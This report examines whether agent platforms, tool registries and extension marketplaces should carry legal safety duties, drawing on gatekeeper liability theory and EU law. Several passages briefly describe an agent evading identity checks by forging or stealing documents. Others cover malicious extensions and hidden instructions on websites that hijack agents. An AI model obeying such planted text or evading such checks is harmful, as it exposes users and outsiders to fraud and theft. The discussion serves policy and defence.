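# Agent platforms and tool registries as a place to regulate autonomous AI

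## What are agent platforms and tool registries?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. An agent platform is a hosted service on which other people build, connect and run agents. A tool registry is an index that agents and their builders use to find out which tools exist and where to get them. Some writers on AI governance want the law to place safety duties on platforms and registries because they stand between the companies that train AI models and the businesses that use agents.

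Most agents today are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. If asked to deal with an overdue bill, the model can describe the steps, but a person still has to find the document and send the email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user as becoming the model's hands. An agent needs extra software to do that work itself. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

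How independent a system must be to count as an agent is partly subjective. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree and does not count a bare model as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 products, includes only systems that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own from a general instruction and can change things on a computer as well as read them.

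### The parts and who controls them

The model developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains the underlying model and usually sells access to it over the internet. The deployer is the business or person that uses an agent for its own purposes, such as a law firm sorting its correspondence or a shop answering customers. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" more broadly, for whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which would often include a hosting company. The narrower sense separates the shop from its hosting company, which matters when deciding which of them should carry a legal duty.

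A tool is any outside program or service that an agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment service. Whoever operates it is the tool provider. If an agent buys a plane ticket through a booking site, the site is the tool and the company that runs it is the tool provider, even if the site wasn't built for agents.

A deployer can build the scaffolding with an agent framework, a software library for building agents, and run the agent on its own machines. Or it can rent the scaffolding from an agent platform, also called an orchestration platform, which runs the agent on the platform's servers. Either way, someone has to connect the agent to real accounts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises in carrying it out. A model can select "delete this file", but the power to delete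 comes from credentials that someone attached to the agent when setting it up.

### What happens in one tool call

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes how the model and the application divide the work of a tool call. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. To use a tool, the model stops and returns a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The application then runs the operation, such as querying a database or creating a file, and sends the output back to the model with the conversation so far. In a multi-step job, this loop repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool request.

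A model only requests a tool call. The surrounding software usually executes it, on machines that the deployer or a platform controls. But for a few common operations, including web search and running code, Anthropic offers to execute the call on its own servers and feed the result straight to the model, so the company that trained the model sometimes also carries out the action.

For this to work, the application needs a way to communicate with each tool. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, to save programmers from writing a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. It can run on the user's computer or on the tool provider's, and the MCP documentation gives the error-tracking company Sentry as an example of the latter. The application,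 which the standard calls the host, opens a separate connection to each server it uses.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification page, gives an example in which an application asks a server for its tools and receives one entry, a tool named "get_weather" that takes the name of a city. The application passes that description to the model. When the model asks for the weather in New York, the application sends the server a call with the tool's name and the city, and the server returns a line of text with the temperature and sky conditions. The format would be the same for a tool that transfers money.

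MCP has spread fast. When the project published its latest version in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so that figure is a poor guide to the number of users. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare also announced their support alongside the release. Plenty of tool use still involves nothing public. Anthropic says the vast majority of its models' tool calls go to tools that customers defined for their own applications. A firm that writes its own function for looking up stock levels, for example, has no reason to list it publicly.

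### Platform, framework, registry, marketplace

Four kinds of intermediary turn up in proposals for regulating agents, and people often run them together.

Microsoft Copilot Studio is a hosted platform, so agents run on a service that Microsoft operates. Staufer and colleagues class it as an enterprise product in which a customer lays out a workflow and places agent steps inside it.

A framework has a publisher but no operator in that sense. For example, the company Fetch.ai publishes uAgents, a Python library for writing agents. Anyone who downloads it can run their agent on a laptop or a rented server.

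The official MCP Registry lists MCP servers but does not host their code. If a programmer writes an MCP server for weather data, the code goes to npm, a public store of software packages, and the registry receives a short file giving the server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes the registry as a "centralized metadata repository" and names Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among its backers. It began in February 2025, when two of the protocol's creators asked the teams behind PulseMCP and Goose to help build a community index (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A working group of the Model Context Protocol project now runs it. Agents are not supposed to query the registry directly. Its maintainers expect other catalogues to copy its entries, perhaps once an hour, and add their own ratings or selections. Servers on a company's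 private network cannot appear in it.

A marketplace distributes extensions, which are installable add-ons that give an agent new instructions or actions. ClawHub, run by the OpenClaw project, is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and that became hugely popular in early 2026. OpenClaw's users call their extensions skills. A skill is typically a text file of instructions in ordinary language, with little or no program code. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how, once a user installs a skill, its text becomes part of the model's input and shapes what the model does next. ClawHub had 33,399 public listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June (Xiong and Zhang, *After the Party*, 2026).

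Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Xiong and Zhang call ClawHub a registry, while *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) calls it and two rivals, SkillHub and SkillsMP, marketplaces. Programmers have long used "registry" for stores such as npm that hold the packages themselves, and *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) observes that nearly all mainstream registries keep both the descriptions and the files. The MCP documentation uses "tool registry" for the temporary list that an application compiles from the servers it has connected to. A statute that put duties on "registries" without defining the word might cover ClawHub and npm, or only the MCP Registry, which holds no code.

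A single company can also fill several of these roles. Fetch.ai belongs to an alliance that runs Agentverse, which *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes as a single stack that hosts agents written with uAgents, helps others discover them and handles payments between them. A smaller company, Manufact, publishes an open-source framework and also sells hosting for MCP servers. Anthropic trains models, started MCP, backs the MCP Registry and keeps its own directory, which listed over 950 MCP servers by July 2026, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A duty would therefore have to attach to an activity, such as running other people's agents or distributing extensions, rather than to a type of company.

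### One invoice, followed through the layers

Even a simple agent can involve many parties. For example, the bookkeeper at a plumbing firm with eight employees might want an agent to read the invoices that suppliers email, extract the totals and file the attachments. She builds it on a hosted platform and adds one extension from a marketplace, a set of instructions for finding the amount due in invoices with different layouts.

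| Party | Role | Part in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing firm | Deployer | Wants the invoices processed and owns the accounts |
| Bookkeeper | User | Writes the instructions and grants access |
| AI company | Model developer | Supplies the model that reads and decides |
| Platform company | Agent platform | Runs the agent and executes its tool calls |
| Cloud company | Compute provider | Rents servers to the platform |
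| Email company | Tool provider | Holds the mailbox |
| File-storage company | Tool provider | Holds the folder for attachments |
| Freelance programmer | Extension author | Wrote the invoice instructions |
| Marketplace company | Marketplace | Distributed the extension |
| Registry maintainers | Tool registry | Listed the storage company's MCP server |
| Suppliers | Outsiders | Send the invoices |

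To set up the agent, the bookkeeper signs in to the platform, describes the job in a few sentences, connects the firm's mailbox and storage folder, and installs the extension. She picks the storage connection from the platform's own catalogue, which copied that entry from the registry. The platform then retrieves lists of the tools that the email and storage servers offer and stores them.

The next morning a supplier's invoice arrives. The platform sends the model the bookkeeper's instructions, the text of the extension and the descriptions of the tools. The model outputs a tool call to read new mail. The platform makes that call with the firm's credentials, the email company returns the message and its attachment, and the platform passes both to the model. Following the freelancer's instructions, the model finds the total and outputs a call to save the attachment in that supplier's folder.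 The platform calls the storage company, which saves the file and confirms. The model then writes a line for the bookkeeper with the supplier's name and the amount. It outputs no further tool calls, so the loop ends after three requests to the model and two tool calls.

The suppliers have no contract with the platform, the AI company or the freelancer, and probably don't know that an agent opens their mail, but the text of their invoices goes into the model alongside the bookkeeper's instructions. The registry's work was finished before the first invoice arrived, and it plays no role in the morning's run. Neither does the marketplace, once the extension is installed.

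The firm could have done all this without the platform. If the bookkeeper's nephew installs OpenClaw on the office computer and downloads a similar skill from ClawHub, the firm runs the loop, and the platform company and its cloud supplier drop off the list. The model developer stays on the list unless the nephew also runs a freely downloadable model on that computer. Both versions are self-hosted stacks, meaning agents whose framework, and sometimes model, runs on machines the user owns or rents.

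### The case for regulating the middle

Small deployers, such as an eight-person plumbing firm, are hard to supervise one at a time. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four vendors that supply most of the most advanced models, and thousands of developers, integrators and deployers who reach those models through cloud platforms, agent platforms and model marketplaces. It leaves open how many platforms there are. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) gives a different reason to look at the layer between vendors and deployers, which is that tool permissions, approvals and records of the agent's activity come together in the orchestration layer. It warns, however, that this layer can apply only rules that software can judge from the information it has while the agent is running. The JOLT Digest, an online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that if an agent's identity and trustworthiness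 come to depend on central registries, its ability to operate will depend on their authority.

Regulators call a place like this a chokepoint, meaning a point that much activity must pass through, so that a rule imposed there reaches many actors at once. The usual rule is a gatekeeper duty, which legally requires an intermediary to prevent or report wrongdoing by those who use its service. For agents, the claim is that the law should place safety duties on platforms because they are fewer than deployers and see more than model developers.

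## What duties have been proposed, and what would make them work?

Legal scholars had a theory of when to hold third parties responsible for other people's wrongdoing long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, a company that wants to use false accounts to sell shares needs an auditor to approve the accounts, so the auditor can stop the fraud by refusing.

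Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied this theory to the internet. He quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should compel someone to act as a gatekeeper:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
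4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, since gatekeeping can strain a gatekeeper's dealings with people who have done nothing wrong.

The first condition is that fines alone don't deter the offender. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, starts from the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so the state can save on policing by raising fines. If a $10,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection deters someone, a $100,000 fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance should deter them equally. But this fails if the offender has only $5,000 to lose. The state then has to catch more offenders, which is expensive, and a gatekeeper who already sees the transaction may be able to catch them for less.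 Unlike a plumbing firm, the anonymous author of a malicious extension may have no premises or bank account, so a regulator may be unable to fine them.

Scholars disagree about the second condition. Huang reads Kraakman as wanting gatekeepers who already have some incentive to act, because such gatekeepers are cheaper to supervise. In the wording Zittrain quotes, however, weak incentives are part of the reason for imposing a legal duty. The two readings are compatible if weak incentives show that a law is needed and any remaining incentive makes the law easier to enforce.

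The third condition is the hardest to meet. A platform could block every harmful agent it hosts and still fail if the people behind those agents set up again on their own machines. Zittrain describes a similar problem in music piracy. The company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but in his view the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of file-sharing software, because newer programs no longer needed a central service that a court could shut down.

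Even when a gatekeeper can prevent wrongdoing, making it liable may not be worthwhile. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where combining it with direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles for a gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a continuing relationship with the client and can watch and influence what the client does. The proposals for agents use all three, often without naming them.

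### Refusing agents that lack identification

In Chan and colleagues' scheme, tool providers screen the agents that try to use their tools. Each agent carries an identifier, which could be a short extra field in a request from one program to another. The identifier can link to an "agent card" that describes the underlying model, the agent's permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. A bank could then refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from an operator it trusts.

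Suppose the plumbing firm's agent paid invoices as well as filing them. The bank would check each payment request for the platform's identifier and for confirmation that the agent was allowed to make payments. If someone later reported a fraudulent payment, a regulator could match the identifier to its card and ask the platform to investigate the agent or shut it down.

This arrangement also covers agents that no platform hosts. An agent running on the office computer still needs the bank to move money. Chan and colleagues propose it for this case, where users run downloadable agents themselves.

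The agent could get around this by opening the bank's website and clicking through it like a person. Chan and colleagues suggest tests that tell people from software, or proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but concede that an agent might forge identity documents or steal real ones. They expect many users to prefer the official connection anyway because it is easier, which is plausible for the bookkeeper but much less so for a thief.

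Chan and colleagues also worry that governments or companies could use their scheme for surveillance, since records about an agent that does much of a person's work are nearly records about that person. And if useful tools accept only agents from certified operators, users will feel pressure to switch to those operators, even if they log too much or serve the user's language badly. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the requirement to dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, or to businesses above a certain size. A free certification service could let people who run their own agents obtain identifiers too.

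The proposal calls for more research and experiments with voluntary standards before anyone adopts the scheme. It also leaves open an alternative to compulsory refusal by tool providers. The law could instead consider a user's compliance when deciding how much that user owes for harm done by an agent they run themselves. The penalty would then fall on the user, and the tool provider would have no duty.

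The same paper also considers having the companies that host agents monitor them in real time and keep activity logs. Monitoring software could check clear rules, such as spending caps and limits on permissions, and pause an unusual action until the user confirms it, as banks do with suspicious payments. It can also compare agents, which matters because one agent moving money quickly may be harmless, while thousands doing so at once could overload a market. Monitoring doesn't require the company to store anything, which is important to business customers who have been promised that nobody keeps their data. Logs are more intrusive, but they help investigators examine harms that monitoring missed.

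An older idea is to have cloud companies do the checking. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for compute providers, and Chan and colleagues draw on it for agents. A cloud company that noticed a very large deployment could ask the customer to prove that it had identifiers, monitoring or logs in place. The company's own records could also help to establish what had run. This works only for deployments that use enough computing power to stand out, so an invoice agent at an eight-person firm would go unnoticed. It would also seriously intrude on privacy. A handful of cloud companies dominate the market, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

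### What marketplaces and hosts would have to do

Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, wants to impose duties on the services that distribute extensions. He wrote a month after the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious extensions in a public marketplace. He argues that a marketplace isn't ready to distribute extensions at scale unless its own records show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it was stopped.

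He lists six minimum duties. The marketplace would verify who published each extension and track its versions. It would state in plain language what each extension can access and, by default, grant only the permissions it needs. Sensitive actions would start in a restricted mode that prevents rapid, repeated changes. Users would get a readable history of what the extension did. The marketplace would have a switch that actually stops an extension from running. It would remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the people affected.

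The marketplace would also publish two figures, coverage and response. Coverage is the percentage of extensions with a verified publisher and clear access disclosures. Response is the typical time the marketplace takes to disable an extension and to remove one it has found to be malicious. Coverage of 95% would mean little if the malicious extensions were all in the other 5%, or if criminals could easily get verified. Bouzoukas accepts that companies can game such figures, so he wants independent reviewers to check samples of the underlying records.

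A marketplace can perform some of these duties much more easily than others. It can verify publishers and display permissions before installation. But after the bookkeeper's nephew has installed a skill from ClawHub, the marketplace can supply a history or stop the skill only if the agent software on the office computer reports back and carries out remote commands. Developers would have to build these functions into the software, and the user would have to leave them in place.

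In 2006, Zittrain expected that as central services disappeared, regulators would ask software authors to write programs that someone could recall or change after users had obtained them. He considered software authors "less palatable" intermediaries than those the law had used before. For agents, a remote switch of this kind would also be a security risk, since whoever took control of it could disable or alter many agents at once.

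A company that hosts agents has fewer of these difficulties because it executes the tool calls itself. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* proposes requiring every hosted agent to have at least an action log that nobody can alter and a way to pass problems to a human. Regulated industries could opt for stricter tiers. At the plumbing firm, the log would show which file the agent saved and when, and the agent could ask the bookkeeper about an invoice whose total looked wrong. The paper analyzes only one platform, Agentverse, and acknowledges that some of the gaps it found may not exist elsewhere.

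Bouzoukas relies mainly on existing institutions to enforce the duties he proposes. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could use consumer protection law to require disclosures, activity records and notices. Public bodies could write the duties into their contracts, so a marketplace without adequate records would lose government business. He says less about what a marketplace should owe when it has met every duty and a malicious extension still gets through.

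A badly designed penalty can discourage the checking it is meant to produce. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases from the 1990s. The online service CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter in its library because the court believed that it did no screening. In the other case, the court treated Prodigy, which marketed itself as family-friendly and did screen messages, as a publisher and held it to a stricter standard. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might respond by becoming more passive. Congress later overrode the decision. A law that held marketplaces liable only if they reviewed extensions would also discourage them from reviewing.

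Huang compares three ways to set the penalty. Under strict liability, the gatekeeper pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Under act-based liability, the law penalises it for omitting a required step. The right choice depends partly on whether wrongdoers can move between gatekeepers. If two marketplaces compete, each can protect itself by checking slightly harder than the other, which pushes malicious authors to its rival. Both may then spend more on checks than the checks are worth to society. Huang favours negligence or act-based rules where gatekeepers push harm onto each other in this way, and strict liability where the main problem is gatekeepers repeating the same checks. Bouzoukas's list of required steps is closest to an act-based rule. ClawHub has at least two rivals that malicious authors could move to.

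Huang also finds that a duty to block wrongdoing works less well when the state catches few wrongdoers. Regulators often discover a gatekeeper's failure by catching the person it let through. If they rarely identify the developers of malicious extensions, a marketplace that checks badly is unlikely to be caught. Independent sampling of marketplace records would help, because a reviewer could find the failure without first finding the developer.

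### What "the orchestration layer" means

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, call for a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer, by which they mean the work of coordinating several agents. One agent might split a job into parts, assign each part to a more specialised agent, pass information between them and pause for a person's approval. A platform company could run that coordinating agent, but a deployer could also run it on its own servers, so regulating orchestration is not the same as regulating agent platforms.

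They do consider new duties for what they call base agents, general-purpose agents that many businesses build into their own products. One of their examples, a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world, would fit none of the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act. The company that assembled a base agent would have to assess and reduce its risks before others built on it. This is the nearest they come to a platform duty, and it would suit a platform's ready-made agents better than the agents its customers build.

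There are three practical arguments for the new category. Dealing with a shared risk once, at its source, is more efficient than making each business that uses the agent deal with it separately. The software around a model can add risks that rules on the model don't cover. And an agent built on a small model may fall outside the rules for powerful models, even if its tools and wide use make it just as dangerous.

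Hacker and Holweg see "no major urgency" for reform. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which existing rules already cover, and that another layer of duties would burden the many small companies that build agents. Cybersecurity and product liability laws cover part of the remaining risk. Hacker and Holweg think the case for reform may grow stronger, though, as agents become less dependent on any one model.

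Their specific proposals for the AI Act therefore bind deployers and model developers. A business that uses an agent for a high-risk purpose would have to review it at fixed minimum intervals and document the results. A business that used a general-purpose agent for a regulated purpose, such as medical diagnosis, would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, even if the agent's original supplier never intended that use. Model developers would have to give these businesses the information they need to comply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act, written before agents were widely used, faces significant obstacles in governing them.

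Hacker and Holweg's contract-law proposals could affect tool providers more directly. They suggest a "traffic light" that shows how much authority an agent has, with a version that other software can read. The plumbing firm might mark its agent as able to order spare parts but not to sign a lease. If a landlord's system accepted a lease from the agent anyway, the lease would not bind the firm, because the landlord should have known the limit. Businesses would have a reason to check the signal even without fines, because ignoring it would risk losing the deal.

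### Whether companies would act without a law

Kraakman's second condition is that private incentives fall short. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alan Chan thinks companies have good reason to build most of what agents need. Customers want agents they can control, so developers have reason to offer spending limits, previews of actions, and ways to undo mistakes. Websites want to keep out spam and still accept purchases, so they have reason to support ways for honest agents to identify themselves.

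Commercial incentives don't always favour the user. A company might set the default spending limit too high or make the undo function hard to find. Alan Chan compares this to credit cards, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges.

He expects a larger gap for risks that spread across many companies. If several businesses use the same agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could place hidden instructions on one supplier's website and hijack the agent at all of them. Few customers choose an agent because it makes that kind of failure less likely. Companies could pool anonymised data to spot such attacks, or agree on emergency brakes that temporarily restrict what agents do, but competition may discourage them from cooperating. The US government standardised emergency trading halts only after the 1987 crash.

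Alan Chan nonetheless recommends little new regulation for now. He wants governments to give agents a way to present official identity documents that others can verify. He also wants governments to monitor whether private systems are secure, fair to competing agents and able to work together. If these systems fall short, governments could convene companies to write standards, or they could regulate. The malicious extensions Bouzoukas describes are evidence that at least one marketplace grew faster than its safeguards, but not that other marketplaces or hosted platforms have the same problem.

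| Proposal | Who would act | What they would do | Pressure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, on tools | Tool providers | Refuse agents without trusted identifiers | Agents lose access; users' liability could reflect compliance |
| Chan and colleagues, on computing | Cloud companies | Ask large customers for proof of safeguards | Left open |
| *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* | Agent platforms | Provide permanent logs and a route to a human | Mandatory baseline |
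| Bouzoukas | Marketplaces | Perform six duties and publish two figures | Consumer protection law and public contracts |
| Hacker and Holweg | Deployers and model developers | Review high-risk agents; share information | The EU's AI Act |
| Alan Chan | Governments | Verify official identities and monitor private systems | Regulation if private systems fail |

### The case for binding developers or deployers instead

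One rival view is that the law should focus on the companies that train models. On this view, an agent only uses abilities its model already has, so a safer model makes every agent built on it safer, whoever hosts the agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes one such proposal, which would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect under product liability law. An injured person could then sue the developer much as they would sue the maker of a faulty car.

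Desai and Riedl (2026) also focus on developers, but they doubt that AI agents need new rules modelled on those for human agents. They argue that ordinary software engineering can address many of the problems that worry legal scholars. According to The Regulatory Review, they claim that the technical connection between an AI agent and its developer may already constrain the agent more tightly than the law constrains a human agent. For instance, when a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request before the agent acts, but the developer has less control if the user has downloaded the model.

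Hacker and Holweg hold that an agent's risks depend mainly on where and how people use it, so a business that deploys an agent for a sensitive use should carry the duties that go with that use. The same agent can sort invoices for one firm and reject job applicants for another, and a mistake in the second case could keep someone from getting a job. Moving the deployer's duties to a platform could also make the deployer less careful.

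Neither argument rules out a platform duty. Kraakman presented third-party liability as a supplement to penalties on the wrongdoer, and a regulator could bind developers, deployers and platforms at once. The dispute is over how much harm the extra duty would prevent, and whether that justifies the burden on honest users and the power platforms would gain. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo warns that badly designed duties can turn private firms into unaccountable enforcers.

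### A simple measure of what a duty would prevent

Three quantities determine how much harm a platform duty would prevent. The first, s, is the share of harmful activity that passes through covered platforms. The second, d, is the share of that activity which the platforms stop. The third, r, is the share of the stopped activity that resumes elsewhere. Each is a number between 0 and 1:

share of harm prevented = s × d × (1 − r)

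The numbers in the following examples are invented. The first example concerns careless users, whose agents cause harm because someone set them up badly. Suppose 60% of this harmful activity passes through covered platforms, the platforms stop half of it, and 40% of what they stop resumes elsewhere. The other 60% of the stopped activity ends for good, so the duty prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18% of the harm.

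Determined attackers are more likely to start again. If 90% of their stopped activity resumes elsewhere, the duty prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3% of the harm. Even if the platforms stopped every attack they hosted, the duty would prevent only 6%. Both figures would be lower if attackers avoided covered platforms from the start, because s would also fall.

The proposals may work better together than apart because they affect different terms in the formula. Platform monitoring mainly raises d. Tool providers can lower r by refusing service to attackers, because an attacker who moves to a self-hosted agent still needs a bank or an email service. If refusals cut r from 0.9 to 0.6, the share of harm prevented would rise from 3% to 12%, even if platforms got no better at detecting attacks.

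This measure is rough. It treats all harmful activity as equally damaging, although one stolen database may matter more than a thousand misfiled invoices. It omits attacks that people never attempt because they expect to be stopped, and the time an attacker loses in moving. It also omits honest users whom a platform blocks by mistake, so a duty could score well and still be a bad idea.

Finally, d should count only what the law adds. If platforms would stop 40% of careless users' harmful activity without any duty, and the duty raises this to 50%, d is 0.1. The duty then prevents 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036, or under 4% of the harm, instead of 18%. If Alan Chan is right about incentives, this correction will be large for the everyday controls that customers already demand, and smaller for failures that spread across many companies.

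## What does the law already require of agent platforms?

A new duty on agent platforms prevents extra harm only if it requires more than existing law does. The EU's AI Act has no category for agent platforms, and neither do the EU's laws on online services, software security and defective products. A platform company's duties therefore depend on which existing categories it fits. American law imposes fewer such duties, though several bills are pending in Congress.

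### Hosted platforms under the AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties among three main roles. A model provider supplies a general-purpose model, a system provider puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its work. Most duties on systems apply only if the system is high-risk, which usually means it is a safety component of a regulated product or is intended for one of eight listed areas. These areas include education and the courts, but not sorting invoices.

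A platform company that sells a ready-made agent under its own brand is a system provider. Its role is less clear when a customer assembles the agent. A business that builds a system for its own use can also be a provider, so a firm that built a hiring agent on a rented platform might be both provider and deployer. The platform company would then be only a supplier, even though its servers execute every step.

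A platform might also sell an agent for any office task and let the customer decide how to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which the European Commission would treat such an agent as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this in the final guidelines, platforms will have a good reason to limit the intended uses of their ready-made agents.

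Article 25 covers changes of purpose and suppliers. For example, a recruiter who sets a general office agent to reject job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under amendments the EU adopted in June 2026, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

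The same article requires third parties that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. This could apply to a storage company that runs an MCP server, the author of a paid extension or the platform company itself. The article exempts anyone who offers tools or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence, so a freelancer who publishes a free skill under such a licence has no such duty to the recruiter. The rule also works poorly for an agent that picks up new tools while running, because nobody has signed an agreement with the suppliers of those tools.

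A broader exemption covers whole AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibitions or are subject to its transparency rules. Publishers of self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw can probably rely on it for ordinary office uses. A company that charges for hosting the same software probably can't, because under the Act's introductory text the open-source exceptions don't cover components that someone monetises, including through a software platform.

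The high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Why the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act depends on three assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and each company involved has a distinct role. An agent can violate all three. If the bookkeeper gives her invoice agent access to the firm's bank account, the agent's risks change immediately, even though the model and the platform's software stay the same.

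The Act's performance standards have a similar problem. High-risk systems must be accurate, but accuracy requires a right answer, which some tasks don't have. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The Act also requires systems to be robust, which suits agents better, but it treats robustness mostly as resistance to technical faults. Protections such as backup servers don't help when an agent is working normally but pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended.

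Providers must also manage risks throughout a system's life. This duty could catch failures that appear only after an agent is in use, but it covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, yet their only duties relevant to its performance are to monitor it and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find these light duties concerning because deployers may have the greatest ability to control an agent in use.

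They would still handle some risks at the model. A model's developer can stop it from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content more reliably than agent builders can by each adding overlapping safeguards. They also think model developers have far more control over deliberate misuse, because developers decide when to release a new capability and who gets it. A voluntary code of practice for the most capable models requires developers who sign it to assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to test their models with tools attached where relevant.

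Model safeguards, however, work better when a single request is obviously harmful than when harm builds up over many steps and several tools. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a model developer can't fully anticipate risks that depend on a particular set of tools in a particular setting. This is the best argument in their paper for placing some duty on parties downstream of the developer, which could include hosted platforms. But the Act would apply to a platform only through one of the Act's existing roles, and a duty on deployers would fill the gap more directly.

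### Other EU duties on hosted platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, has applied in full since February 2024. It defines a hosting service as one that stores information supplied by its users at their request. An agent platform stores its customers' instructions and files, so it very likely qualifies as a host. A host must give people a way to report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. It must also alert the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

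These duties concern stored information. If a malicious extension makes the bookkeeper's agent send bank details to a thief, a report could lead the platform to remove the extension, but the Digital Services Act does not govern the tool call that sent the details. The Act also bars authorities from placing hosts under a general obligation to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity. A national law that made platforms watch every agent for any sign of crime might conflict with this ban, while a duty to check for one defined danger would be easier to defend.

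Which EU security law applies to a platform depends partly on how customers get the software. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include downloadable software. It also covers remote processing that the product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. A platform that customers reach only through a web browser is mostly outside the Act. If the company also offers a desktop app that can't work without its servers, the Act can cover those servers as part of the product. Browser-only platforms are more likely to fall under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires medium-sized and large cloud companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents.

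From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

The new Product Liability Directive takes the opposite approach to hosted software, treating software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A person injured by a defective agent could sue the platform company that made it and would not have to prove that the company was careless.

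This helps only some victims. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. If the agent wiped the bookkeeper's family photographs, she could have a claim. If it wiped the plumbing firm's invoices or paid a fraudulent bill, the firm would have to rely on its contract or other national law. Many everyday failures of business agents cause losses of this second kind.

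### Marketplaces between host and seller

A marketplace such as ClawHub stores extensions and shows them to the public. Under the Digital Services Act, this makes it an "online platform", a type of hosting service with additional duties. These include handling complaints about its decisions, giving priority to reports from approved expert bodies and suspending users who frequently post obviously illegal material. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from most of these duties, but they must still let people report illegal content.

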